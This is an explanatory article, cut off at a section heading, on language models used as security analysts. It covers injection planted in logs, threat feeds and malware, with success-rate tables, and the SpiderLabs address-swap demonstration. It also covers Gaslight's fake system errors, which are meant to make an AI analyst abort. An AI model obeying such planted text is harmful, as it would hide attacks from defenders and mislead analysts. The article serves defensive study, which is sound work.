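# Prompt injection, fabricated findings and dual use in language models that work as cybersecurity analysts

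## How language models are used in security work and where they can fail

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue text it is given. Security teams use these models to help them read system logs, alerts, suspicious files, source code and reports about attackers. Much of this reading falls to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. The SOC's monitoring tools produce more alerts than its analysts can examine carefully, and most of those alerts turn out to be harmless.

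Language models that help with security work also have three weaknesses. An attacker can plant instructions in material the model will later read, so that it follows them instead of its user's. This is called indirect prompt injection. The model can also fabricate findings, a form of hallucination in which it reports a vulnerability, trace, culprit or event that the evidence does not support. The third weakness is dual use, because the skills that make a model useful to defenders also make it useful to intruders.

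### One alert, from event to verdict

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe an alert that shows the whole path. They spent fourteen months in a large university's SOC, where two of them worked shifts as analysts. They also built the Companion, an assistant based on a language model, which other analysts used on live alerts during the last four months.

A detection rule raised an alert when a Windows computer on the campus network made an encrypted connection to a public website that shows visitors their own internet address. Ordinary software makes such connections, but so do infostealers, malicious programs that collect passwords and other data, because their operators want to know the victim's address.

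Rules of this kind are signatures, fixed patterns that known attacks leave behind. The alternative is to model normal behaviour and flag departures from it (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025, *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers*). Most SOCs gather the resulting records in a security information and event management system (SIEM), a searchable store of logs from across the organisation that also applies its own rules. An attack can already be missed at this stage, because if no rule fires there is no alert, and a model that works only on alerts never receives the record.

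The next task is triage, which means deciding which alerts are real attacks, which are harmless and which need a closer look. Junior analysts usually do it and pass the serious cases upwards. For a typical alert at the university, an analyst would check the outside address against threat intelligence (collected information about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave), search the SIEM for the internal machine that had contacted that address, work out which device held the machine's network address at the time, and find the device's owner. Each lookup depends on the result of the previous one. Banstola and colleagues observed that analysts spend much of a shift copying values from one browser tab into another, and only a small fraction of it making judgements.

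The Companion retrieves the alert itself, calls a search tool, and keeps searching for missing information until it can draft a report with an assessment, a recommendation and screenshots of the evidence. Everything it retrieves goes into the model's context, the text available to the model when it generates its next words. At the university, an analyst then reads the draft, changes or discards it, and closes the case. Other tools produce simpler output, such as a label for each alert or a short summary of an incident.

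The Companion's draft for this alert wrongly named a known infostealer and reported it as though it were on the campus computer. The alert's reference notes linked to a page about that malware and gave its file hash, a fingerprint computed from the file. Such a hash is an indicator of compromise, a concrete trace of an attack, only if somebody finds the file. Nothing tied the file to the computer, and the draft itself recorded that a search there had found no matching activity. The analyst closed the case as benign.

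Banstola and colleagues recorded this as the only fabrication in 108 cases. They were studying what analysts did with the drafts, and nobody reinvestigated the cases independently, so one in 108 should not be taken as an error rate. The Companion ran mostly on GLM-4.7-Flash, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a single machine inside the SOC, so the episode is weak evidence about the largest models.

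### Other uses, and the difference between a copilot and an agent

Security teams use language models for many tasks besides triage. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations and sorted the uses they described into fifteen kinds. Almost all of the interviewees found models helpful for summarising threat intelligence, which arrives each day in greater volume than anyone can read. Some had used a model to write detection rules, with mixed results; one engineer complained that it didn't know the specific products and mixed them up. A few considered malware analysis, such as asking a model to explain a deliberately scrambled script or to summarise what a suspicious program did when run in isolation. Using models to write reports was popular because analysts dislike the task. One engineer who was still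 testing this use when interviewed later wrote that it had gone into production. Beyond daily alert handling, developers and security teams also use models to review source code for vulnerabilities and propose repairs.

In many of these jobs the model is a copilot that advises a human analyst and does not act by itself. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises a field study of such use, in which 45 analysts at one organisation sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. The largest group of queries, 31%, was about commands, mostly what a command does or how to write one. Another 22% were about writing and editing. In 41% of interactions, the analyst made only one query.

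An agent, by contrast, chooses and runs tools, such as searches, scans or commands, over several steps. The Companion is a tightly limited agent. Its tools can only read data, so a run that goes wrong wastes an investigation but changes nothing in the university's systems. Other organisations go further. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees told Thurner and colleagues that a model already automated part of its incident response, including the handling of alerts about an account logging in from two distant places within an impossibly short time.

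Most interviewees wanted language models to assist with triage rather than automate it, but those who disagreed had a reasonable argument. One analyst pointed out that an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day, whereas a slow response to a real intrusion may do far more damage.

### Why evidence can act as instructions

A language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the analyst's question, the alert and the search results as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), with no strict separation between them. It answers by continuing that sequence.

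Developers use special labels to mark where the user's words begin and where a tool's output begins. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes these role boundaries as the intended defence against injection, since a model should treat any passage labelled as tool output as data, whatever it contains. But the labels are also part of the model's input, and the model has to infer from them how much authority each passage has. The paper's experiments link successful attacks to errors in this inference, where a model treats a passage from a low-privilege source as if it came from a more trusted one.

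Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older flaw in which an attacker types database commands into an input such as a search box and a careless program runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that prompt injection differs on this point because current language models enforce no security boundary inside a prompt. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports his conclusion that defenders may never be able to eliminate this class of flaw completely, so they should concentrate on limiting the damage.

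A language model in a SOC reads hostile text far more often than an office assistant that summarises web pages, because its evidence consists largely of records of what attackers did. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists the log fields whose contents an outsider can choose: the web address a visitor requests, the description a browser gives of itself, the username someone tries at a login page, and the domain name a machine looks up. On the open web, an attacker has to get text onto a page that the victim's model will later retrieve, but in a SOC the defender's own systems log the attacker's text. A request that probes a server for a weakness leaves a log entry, and the same request can carry a message for the model that reads the log. The sender needs no password and no access to the internal network.

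The attacker may want a benign label on a malicious event, a summary that leaves the attack out, or advice to do nothing. How often this works depends heavily on the task. Pandey and Bhujang tested GPT-4o mini, a small and older model, and found that summaries were the most vulnerable. The other uses have the same problem, because malware authors write the files that analysts give to a model, and a stranger may have written the code under review. Practitioners are aware of the problem, and Thurner and colleagues' interviewees kept raising prompt injection even though it was not on the list of risks they were given.

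On the campus alert's path, injection would begin when a sensor records text that an outsider chose, and it would take effect when that text reaches the model's context. Fabrication needs no attacker and arises at the end of the path, as the model drafts its report. Dual use lies partly outside the path, since an intruder may have prepared the attack with a similar model before any sensor recorded anything. It also arises when an analyst asks a model how a piece of malware works, because an intruder could ask the same question. A provider that blocks the intruder will sometimes refuse the analyst too, which is called a false refusal.

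### Counting the errors

A false positive is a harmless item that the model reports as an attack or flaw, and a false negative is a real attack or flaw that it reports as harmless. In the example below, which uses invented counts, a model sorts 1,000 alerts, of which 20 are real attacks.

| | Real attack | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Model reports an attack | 15 | 35 (false positives) |
| Model reports harmless | 5 (false negatives) | 945 |

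Precision, the share of reported items that are real, is 15 out of 50, or 30%. Recall, the share of real items that the model reports, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. When attacks are this rare, overall accuracy is almost useless to a SOC. The model gets 960 of the 1,000 alerts right, but a program that called every alert harmless would get 980 right. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless alerts that the model flags, can also mislead. Here it is 35 out of 980, under 4%, even though 70% of the model's alarms are false.

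When a successful injection hides an attack, the attack moves from the top left cell of the table (true positives) to the bottom left (false negatives), so recall falls. A fabricated finding tends to add false positives, as it did on the campus alert. It can also be missing from the table, because the table counts only verdicts and a report with a correct verdict can still contain an invented detail.

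Many errors involve neither prompt injection nor fabricated findings. A model can also misread normal activity because it lacks local knowledge. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that a model kept flagging nightly backups as data theft, since large encrypted transfers at night look like theft to anyone who doesn't know the schedule. Banstola and colleagues saw something similar at a university, where the Companion labelled 40 alerts uncertain and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Of those 26, 15 came from a single pattern, in which someone on campus used a common service that makes a private machine reachable from the internet. The analysts knew this was ordinary at a university, where students run their own devices, but the Companion had no tool that could have provided that information.

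SOC staff have traditionally complained about false positives, which waste their time. The people Thurner and colleagues interviewed worried more about false negatives as they handed more work to models and expected colleagues to check less. Missed attacks are also harder to count than false alarms, which analysts discover by investigating them. A missed attack goes unnoticed until someone reviews what the model dismissed or the intruder does visible damage.

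### What the 2026 SANS survey measured

The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, surveys them each year about AI. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) covers 536 security and IT professionals. Of these, 78% were actively using AI in their cybersecurity strategy, up from 50% a year earlier, and 63% reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45%.

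Bromiley's report does not include the wording of the two questions. *SANS 2024 AI Survey* (Edmonson and Bromiley, 2024) did, and if SANS kept that wording, neither question is specifically about language models. The 2024 survey asked, "Is your organization currently using AI technology as part of its cybersecurity strategy?" The most common uses that year were spotting anomalies and detecting malware, which older kinds of machine learning also do. A separate 2026 question asked specifically about generative AI for security tasks, and 80% said their organisation used it, 41% under strict policy and 39% informally with no policy. The leading tasks were analysing logs (56%), explaining threats (51%) and writing code (50%).

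It is also not entirely clear who answered the survey. Bromiley writes that 4% of organisations had no plans to adopt AI, but also that all 536 respondents confirmed their organisation was using it or planning to. These statements cannot both be true of the same sample. If SANS screened out non-adopters in 2026 but not before, part of the 28-point rise reflects the change in sample. A second SANS survey gives some support for the reported level of AI use, though not for the rise. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that 79% of 444 respondents used AI or machine learning, though only 36% had made it part of a defined SOC workflow.

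The 2024 version of the question behind the 63% asked AI users whether they had faced "any significant shortcomings of AI in detecting or responding to cyber threats". One bad experience is enough for a yes, so the question measures the share of users who have met a serious problem, not how often the tools fail. If the 2026 figure also covers only users, it amounts to roughly half of the whole sample. The main complaints were false positives, trouble recognising new threats, and confident output that was wrong, and did not include prompt injection.

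A more informative 2026 question, which Bromiley does print, asked how many times in the past twelve months an AI security tool's guidance had led the team in the wrong direction. Of the respondents, 32% answered "never," while 65% reported at least one occasion, including 9% who reported more than twenty. But the results don't show how much guidance each team received, and twenty bad leads among fifty would mean something very different from twenty among fifty thousand.

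The survey has fourteen sponsors, including Google and Microsoft (SANS Institute, 2026), and Bromiley works for the company Prophet Security. Vendors benefit much more from a high adoption figure than from a high failure figure, so the 63% failure figure is somewhat easier to believe than the 78% adoption figure. The failure figure may even be too low, because only 25% of respondents said their organisation tracked recall, the share of real attacks that a tool detects. Most of these teams therefore have no routine count of the attacks their tools miss.

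## Instructions planted in logs and alerts

### How an outsider's text gets into the logs

An outsider with no account can put text in an organisation's logs through web requests, login attempts and domain lookups. The logging software copies that text unchanged because an investigator may later need to know exactly what arrived.

A sender can plant instructions in a log even if their login fails or a firewall blocks their request, because both leave a record. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes a demonstration at the DEF CON conference in August 2026, in which the security company Tenet sent a request that Cloudflare's firewall blocked and logged word for word. An AI agent later read the planted text while reviewing that log entry.

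Intruders tampered with logs long before language models existed. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) explains that in classic log injection, the intruder typically abuses the log's format to forge an entry or cut one short. Programmers can prevent much of this by enforcing the format. But text aimed at a language model can be an ordinary, well-formed value, so enforcing the format doesn't stop it. Pasquini and colleagues got such text into monitoring data by sending requests that cause errors, because programs often log an error together with the input that caused it. They needed no privileged access to the target and no prior knowledge of its internals.

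Earlier research on indirect prompt injection mostly concerned web pages and documents. Users can often do without any particular page, but a security operations center (SOC) can't ignore a record just because it looks hostile. Its detection rules select hostile-looking records, so a request carrying an attack is more likely than ordinary traffic to reach the model, along with any instructions planted in it.

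Planting instructions in logs also has disadvantages for the attacker. An outsider usually doesn't know which model will read the text or what standing instructions it has, and normally never sees its answer, so the attacker has little chance to learn from a failure. The planted text stays in the log, where an analyst who opens the original record can see that somebody tried to deceive the tool.

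Planted text can also reach an alert through threat intelligence, because many SIEMs automatically add information from outside services about an address or file. Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC*, point out that an attacker could submit an indicator to a public feed with instructions in its description. The text would have no effect until a harmless event inside an organisation triggered a lookup. This is closer to injection through web pages, because the attacker depends on the victim consulting a particular source.

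### Pandey and Bhujang's experiment

Pandey and Bhujang measured how often text in a log record changes a model's output. The attacker in their study can send traffic to an organisation's public services but can't alter the logs afterwards. The model has no tools, so the only harm is that it gives an analyst bad information.

For each task, the researchers generated 200 log records, 120 malicious and 80 harmless, modelled on two public research datasets. The malicious records showed attempts such as SQL injection, logins with stolen passwords, and data smuggled out through domain lookups. They added planted text to one randomly chosen field of every malicious record and left the harmless ones unchanged. GPT-4o mini then had to label each record, summarise it, or recommend a response.

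Researchers compared four classes of planted text. Direct overrides are commands for the model to ignore its instructions. Persona hijacks are false claims that someone with authority has already cleared the record. Context manipulation imitates the structure around a record, so the attacker's text seems to come from the logging tool or another analyst. Obfuscated payloads are commands disguised as encoded data.

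Pandey and Bhujang tested every combination of class and task under four defence settings, for a total of 48 conditions. In the first setting, the standing instructions only gave the model its role. In the second, tags marked the start and end of each field, and the instructions warned that field values were untrusted data. The third added a keyword filter that replaced suspicious phrases before the model read them. The fourth kept the tags but not the filter, and restricted the model's output to a fixed form, such as one of three labels or one of three prewritten recommendations.

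A planted instruction succeeded in the labeling task if the model called a malicious record benign, and in the recommendation task if the model advised doing nothing or argued against escalating the case. A summary counted as a success for the attacker if it left out the attack, accepted the planted instruction, or ended with a benign verdict that the record contradicted. The table shows the attack success rate for each condition except the obfuscated payloads, which never succeeded.

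| Task | Planted text | No defence | Tagged fields | Tags and filter | Tags and fixed form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Direct override | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Label | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label | Forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | Direct override | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
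| Recommendation | Direct override | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| Recommendation | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation | Forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Direct overrides, which simply order the model to ignore earlier instructions, had no effect on labels, even without defences. Pandey and Bhujang attribute this to safety training, since this is the best-known form of the attack. False claims of authority got the model to label 82 of the 120 malicious records as benign.

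None of the 48 conditions tested malicious records without planted text, so the study did not directly measure how often the model would have missed these attacks anyway. However, the model called no malicious record benign when the planted text was a direct override or an obfuscated payload. This result largely makes up for the missing measurement, because it shows that the model could evidently recognise the attacks. According to the paper, the false claim of authority changed how much weight the model gave to evidence it had already noticed.

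### Why summaries are easier to corrupt than labels

Without defences, forged structure succeeded on 17% of labels and 96% of summaries. Those summaries rarely carried an explicit benign label. The model usually left the attack out, described it in milder terms, or concluded that nobody needed to act. A monitoring program that checked only for explicit benign labels would have missed nearly all of these summaries. It would also have missed most of those corrupted by false authority, which succeeded 49% of the time but produced an explicit benign label only 7% of the time.

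Pandey and Bhujang attribute the difference to the number of decisions a summary requires. The model has to choose which evidence matters, what to leave out and how to express doubt, and planted text can affect each choice.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. A softened description counted as a failed summary, but downgrading a malicious record to suspicious did not count as a failed label. This can't explain much of the gap, because these downgrades stayed below 8% in every labelling condition. Even if all of them had counted, forged structure would have succeeded on at most 25% of labels.

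A second experiment supports the idea that the form of the answer matters. *The Dark Side of Autonomy* (Nakajima, 2026), a talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference, describes a test of an agent that investigates computers after a suspected break-in. The attacker had already taken over a Windows machine and hidden text in the data the agent would collect from it, to make the agent report that it had found nothing. This attacker is stronger than an outsider who can only send requests. Nakajima worded the instruction to investigate in four ways, from formal to casual, and ran each version 50 times on each of four models.

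| Form of the request | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fields | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 10% | 44% | 34% | 100% |
| Brief review | 34% | 72% | 96% | 100% |
| Casual question | 0% | 88% | 74% | 98% |

The formal request asked for a verdict, a confidence score, reasons and a list of suspicious traces, each in its own field. The attack almost never worked against this request. With Qwen3-235B, the attack's success rate rose from zero to 100% when the analyst asked for a concise evaluation instead. Nakajima credits the fixed fields and fixed objective, which leave less room for planted text to divert the task. But the formal request also gave the agent step-by-step instructions and listed the signs to look for, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of clearer instructions.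 No attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash when the question was casual, so a looser request wasn't always worse.

These results agree with Pandey and Bhujang's findings for summaries, where a fixed form cut the success rate of forged structure from 96% to 38%, but not with their findings for labels, where false claims of authority succeeded more often with a fixed form than with tags alone. The difference may be because Nakajima's form required the model to list suspicious traces and give reasons, whereas a bare label lets it give a verdict without addressing the evidence.

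Planted text also affects summaries more often when fewer log entries surround it. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* describes 2,250 runs in which five small open models summarised web logs. The planted text was meant to get an attacker's email address into the summary as the place to report the incident. It succeeded in 16.1% of runs overall, but in 60.4% of runs when the search covered only ten log entries and one of them was poisoned. SOC analysts often create such small batches by narrowing a search to the most suspicious events.

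With 50 entries, one of them poisoned, the attack never succeeded, even though the poisoned entry reached the model every time. With 100 entries, the attack also never succeeded, but the search step never passed the poisoned entry to the model. Only the first result is evidence that the models resisted the attack. A 0% success rate is ambiguous in the same way for any tool that searches logs before the model reads them. The models had roughly nine billion parameters or fewer, so the percentages are a poor guide to current commercial systems.

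### What the four settings changed

In Pandey and Bhujang's study, the average attack success rate across all tasks and classes fell from 26.6% without defences to 17.3% with tagged fields, 13.2% with the filter and 11.8% with fixed forms. These averages understate the danger because they include the obfuscated payloads, which never worked, and the direct overrides, which rarely did. For false authority and forged structure, the two classes that pose the practical threat, the average fell from about 51% to 33% with tags, 22.5% with the filter and 23.5% with fixed forms. Fixed forms had no advantage over the filter against these two classes. Their overall average was lower because they nearly eliminated the direct overrides.

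For false authority on labels, tags cut the attack success rate from 68% to 15%, but it was 22% with the filter and 33% with fixed forms. Pandey and Bhujang explain that the filter damages some of the false claims before the model reads them, while a fixed form applies only after the model has read them intact. They argue that when the model then has just two answers to choose from, its deference to the supposed administrator makes it choose benign more often.

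That explanation covers the difference between 22% and 33%. It doesn't explain why the filter did worse than tags alone, when it should only have removed some of the false claims. That difference is about eight records out of 120, which is within the paper's margin of error of seven to nine percentage points, so it may be due to chance. The jump from 15% to 33% is too big to be chance, but the explanation for it is also incomplete, because it refers to a choice between two answers while the method description lists three labels.

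A SOC can't assume that adding a restriction makes a tool safer. It has to test the whole setup on the task it will perform, using classes of attack that work. GPT-4o mini would have scored perfectly on labels in a test made up only of direct overrides.

### Newer and larger models

Pandey and Bhujang tested one small model from 2024 on synthetic records. Real logs contain cut-off values, parsing errors and vendor-specific fields, which might help or hinder an attacker. Their study also shows how quickly such results become outdated. They also ran a simulated analyst, a simple program whose responses followed success rates from earlier research. The simulation predicted that direct overrides would hide 92% of malicious records without defences, but the figure for the real model was zero.

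The most recent test, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), simulated a company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure, with 35 log sources and 26 types of attack. Two Google models, Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, triaged the resulting alerts. The model received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it, some background on the people and machines involved, and an instruction to treat every field as untrusted data. The system closed the alert if the model answered "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7.

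When Canale planted instructions in half of the fields that an attacker could write, neither model closed any attack cases. When he planted them in every such field of the attack's events, Flash-Lite closed one case, while Gemini 4 closed none and escalated them. The first test had only 13 cases for one model and seven for the other, and zero successes in seven attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about one in three. Still, the result is very different from the 68% success rate of false authority against GPT-4o mini.

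Planted instructions were also not the main reason that the models dismissed attacks. In Canale's experiments, language models removed 90% of the false positives they were given, but they also wrongly dismissed between 31% and 44% of the attacks, even without planted instructions. They dismissed more attacks when the attacker filled the same fields with a plausible innocent explanation for what the logs showed.

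A cover story is false evidence rather than prompt injection in the strict sense, because it contains no instruction. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data might accept it, as a human analyst might. Pasquini and colleagues used a similar method against systems that use GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to diagnose technical faults. Their planted text gives a believable but false cause for an error, along with a harmful repair. Telling a model to ignore orders inside logs does little against this. The model needs a way to check the story against a record that the attacker can't write to, such as the organisation's own schedule of planned work.

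Other results from 2026 are less reassuring than the Gemini 4 test. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average attack success rate of 83.4% on three commercially deployed models without defences. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) found large differences between models that could run commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never carried out a planted command word for word, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in 86.2% of trials.

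These percentages aren't directly comparable. Karanjai and colleagues counted several kinds of success, including false alarms and leaked information, whereas Canale counted only attack cases that the model closed. His models also had an explicit warning about untrusted fields, which may explain part of their resistance. The strongest current models probably resist crude planted instructions much better than GPT-4o mini or the weaker open models, at least when they have such a warning and only need to give a verdict. Canale did not test summaries, the task on which GPT-4o mini did worst.

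### The SpiderLabs demonstrations and Microsoft's response

Planted text can also change a fact inside a summary that otherwise looks complete. In *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, published in September 2025, Tom Neaves of SpiderLabs, the research team of the security company LevelBlue, had a language model act as a SOC assistant and summarise log entries that contained planted text. The text told the model to replace the address the request came from and not to mention the change. In web server entries, he tested the text in the field where the browser identifies itself and then in the requested URL. In an entry from a remote login service, he put it in the username.

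The planted instruction worked each time. The source address is often the first thing an analyst looks up or blocks, so a wrong one can send an investigation to the wrong machine and leave the real source unblocked. An analyst who read only the summary would have had no reason to doubt it, because it described the rest of the event correctly.

Plain orders like LevelBlue's mostly failed in Pandey and Bhujang's study. But LevelBlue's orders were meant to change one detail in a summary, while those in the study were meant to hide a whole attack. LevelBlue doesn't name the models, shows only one event per test, and doesn't report how many attempts failed. Its demonstrations show that the change is possible, but not how often it would happen.

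Neaves withheld the details of a third demonstration, which involved Windows, until he published LevelBlue's *Scenario 3* in January 2026. When someone fails to log in to a Windows machine, the system records the username and domain they entered. The documentation he consulted gave a short limit for usernames, but he found that Windows logged much longer values in both fields, which left ample room for planted text. The model's summary then attributed a failed login to an unrelated payroll computer. An attacker could use such a decoy to keep analysts busy while the real attack continued elsewhere.

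The Microsoft product involved was Windows event logging. Neaves did not test Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for security teams, and the model that wrote the false summary is unnamed. He reported the long fields to Microsoft before publishing. According to LevelBlue, Microsoft's security response team decided the issue did not meet the threshold for immediate servicing under its public "bug bar", the criteria it uses to rank reported flaws.

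There is a good case for that decision. The Windows event accurately recorded what the sender had typed and where the attempt came from, and the false information first appeared in the model's summary. Microsoft's criteria for Windows define tampering as the modification of data or settings, and nobody had modified the log. Its criteria for AI systems don't clearly support Neaves either. They rate a prompt injection as critical or important if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, and they list influence over a model's output alone as a separate case. Shortening the fields in Windows would also still leave every web server and remote login service open to the same method. The decision was only about urgency, so it doesn't rule out a later fix.

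One objection is that developers who build tools on top of Windows logs may rely on the documented length limit, and a value several times longer gives an attacker space that the developers didn't plan for. Enforcing a limit usually takes little work. The developers of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, responded to a similar report by cleaning and shortening the values that their program logged, according to PointGuard AI's *OpenClaw Log Poisoning Enables Indirect Prompt Injection Risk*.

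Microsoft's Windows criteria also assign the higher rating to a flaw that becomes more serious when combined with something Windows does by design. That rule doesn't obviously cover a combination with somebody else's language model, which is how the harm arose here. The company that makes the log can blame the model, and the company that makes the model can blame the hostile text in the log, which leaves the SOC that connected the two to deal with the problem.

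Planted text is evidence of an attack, so shortening what Windows stores could destroy some of that evidence. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which proposes a system for investigating intrusions in cloud services, recommends that the system's reports quote planted strings verbatim, since suppressing evidence is also a failure. It also recommends shortening and neutralising fields that may contain such strings before the model reads them. A SOC can do both by keeping the original record and giving the model a cleaned copy.

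Microsoft's decision seems reasonable for Windows, but it would be much harder to defend for a product that writes the summaries. A summarising tool can prevent this deception without relying on the model. The log already holds the source address and the computer's name in separate fields, and a few lines of ordinary code can copy them into the report next to the model's summary.

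## Malware and software packages written to mislead AI analysis

The author of a malicious program controls almost everything in the file that an analyst gives to a model, including its comments, names and stored text. This is more control than an outsider has when planting text in a log, where the organisation's own software writes all but a few fields. Since early 2025, some malware authors have included text intended for AI tools to read.

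### How a file's text reaches the model

Programmers usually write software as source code and then compile it into machine code, which is very hard for people to read. An analyst who has only the compiled program uses a decompiler, a tool that reconstructs approximate source code from it. Other tools extract the readable text in the file, the system functions the program can call, and details such as its version number and date. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) explain in *ALIBI* that a whole program usually doesn't fit in a model's context, so practical systems give the model a selection of this material.

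Some models also operate the tools themselves. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes set-ups in which a model works with a decompiler during an analysis and sometimes has permission to run commands on the analyst's computer.

Text in a software package can reach the model more directly. A package is a bundle of ready-made code that developers download from a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Much of it is source code, so a scanner can paste a file, including its comments, into the model's context.

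A computer skips comments when it runs a program, and a program can contain text it never uses. A malware author can therefore add text for a model without breaking the malware. The model reads whatever the extraction tools supply, even if a computer would never run it.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Binaries Talk Back*, points out that extraction tools are correct to report text planted in a program. The error comes when the model treats that text as an order or as evidence of what the program does. In tests with 20 specially written programs and two models, the models proposed a planted unsafe action in 35 of 40 cases, and never proposed it when the planted text was absent. Presenting everything from the file purely as data reduced the number to 15.

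One piece of planted text can also look like several pieces of evidence. Suppose an attacker adds a phrase about password theft to a program that can't steal passwords. A text extractor and a decompiler may both display the phrase, and a report can then cite two tools for a claim that rests on one line of text. Santos-Grueiro tested this with three real analysis tools and 16 further programs. A check that counted each tool's record separately accepted all 32 false claims in reports that combined the tools. When the check grouped records that came from the same place in the file, it accepted none of the false claims and still accepted all 32 true ones.

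### What malware authors want from the planted text

The published cases have three aims. Some are meant to make the model call the file harmless. Others are meant to make it abandon the analysis, for example by making it appear that its own system has failed. The rest include text on a subject that the model's safety rules forbid, so that it will refuse the task.

An analyst can compare a false "harmless" verdict with the evidence, but a model that abandons or refuses the analysis gives no verdict to compare. The damage then depends on the software around the model, which may hold the file for another check or treat the missing verdict as a sign that there was nothing to find.

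### Claims that a file is harmless

The earliest case in Fetterman's *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (2026) is FRUITSHELL, a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. In a comment at the top, the script's author assured AI tools that it was harmless and described an innocent calculation that it doesn't perform. Over the following 15 months, Fetterman's team at Cisco found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four separate sources. This shows that the idea spread, but not that it worked, because copying a comment takes almost no effort.

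Skynet, which Check Point Research described in June 2025, looks more like an experiment than finished malware. An anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded it to VirusTotal, a public service that checks files with many antivirus products. The program set up resources it never used and printed the private files it collected instead of sending them to anyone. It also contained a direct override, an instruction for the AI model analyzing it to take on a different task and report that it had found no malware.

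Check Point Research gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Both continued the analysis, and neither gave the planted answer. It did not report the override working on any model. Pandey and Bhujang's direct overrides also failed on log labels.

False explanations can mislead a model much more effectively than direct orders. Choi and colleagues began with 50 malicious Windows programs, of which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, recognised 35 as malicious. The model called none of those 35 harmless when the researchers planted direct orders in them, but it called 30 harmless when they planted a false account of the program as legitimate software. In a repeat of the test with false accounts, it called 29 harmless without a defence and 15 when the researchers warned it to distrust any claims in a file about the file itself.

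Two newer models, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, never called an altered program harmless, but GPT-5.5 Pro rated 25 of the 35 less than malicious, usually "suspicious", and Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 15. These figures may overstate the effect, because Choi and colleagues chose the 35 programs using Gemini's original verdicts rather than each model's own. For example, GPT-5.5 Pro rated nine programs suspicious both with and without the planted text. The researchers also assumed that the altered programs still worked because they had left the executable parts unchanged, and did not run them to check.

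Fetterman tested techniques from real malware, and the most effective one changed the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. The malware comprised 84 samples from four families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. Fetterman's team searches specifically for files with planted text, so the number of samples doesn't show how common planted text is in malware.

### False system failures in Gaslight

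SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a much more complete program than Skynet. Gaslight is a backdoor for Macs that can steal browser data, command histories and the file where macOS stores passwords. It can also give its operator a live command line on the victim's machine. SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, has high confidence that Gaslight belongs to a group of North Korea-aligned operations.

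SentinelLABS found 38 fake system messages inside the program. They report problems such as an expired access token, a lack of memory, a full disk and repeated failures, and some warn of security flaws that don't exist. The text around them imitates the markers that an analysis tool might use to separate a file's contents from the tool's own instructions. SentinelLABS concluded that the author wanted the model to abort the analysis, cut it short or refuse to continue.

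A fake error message in malware could plausibly make an agent stop its analysis, because the agent also receives real error messages from its tools, and stopping is often the right response to a full disk. To recognise the fake, the model has to keep track of where the message came from, which current models do unreliably. The software that runs the agent can avoid this problem by measuring the free disk space itself and comparing the result with the model's stated reason for stopping.

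SentinelLABS examined Gaslight without running it and reported no test of the fake messages on an AI tool, so its report doesn't show whether they would stop one. On 23 June 2026, none of VirusTotal's static engines, which inspect a file without running it, detected the sample. This isn't evidence that the planted text worked, because the text targeted language models, not these engines. By the time Moonlock published *New Gaslight malware uses prompt injection to evade AI analysis*, 29 security vendors detected a Gaslight sample.

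A cruder way to make an analysis fail is to use up the model's context before it reaches the malicious code. The security company ESET mentions an npm package whose author apparently tried this by placing tens of thousands of repetitions of one phrase before that code.

### Text about weapons in software packages

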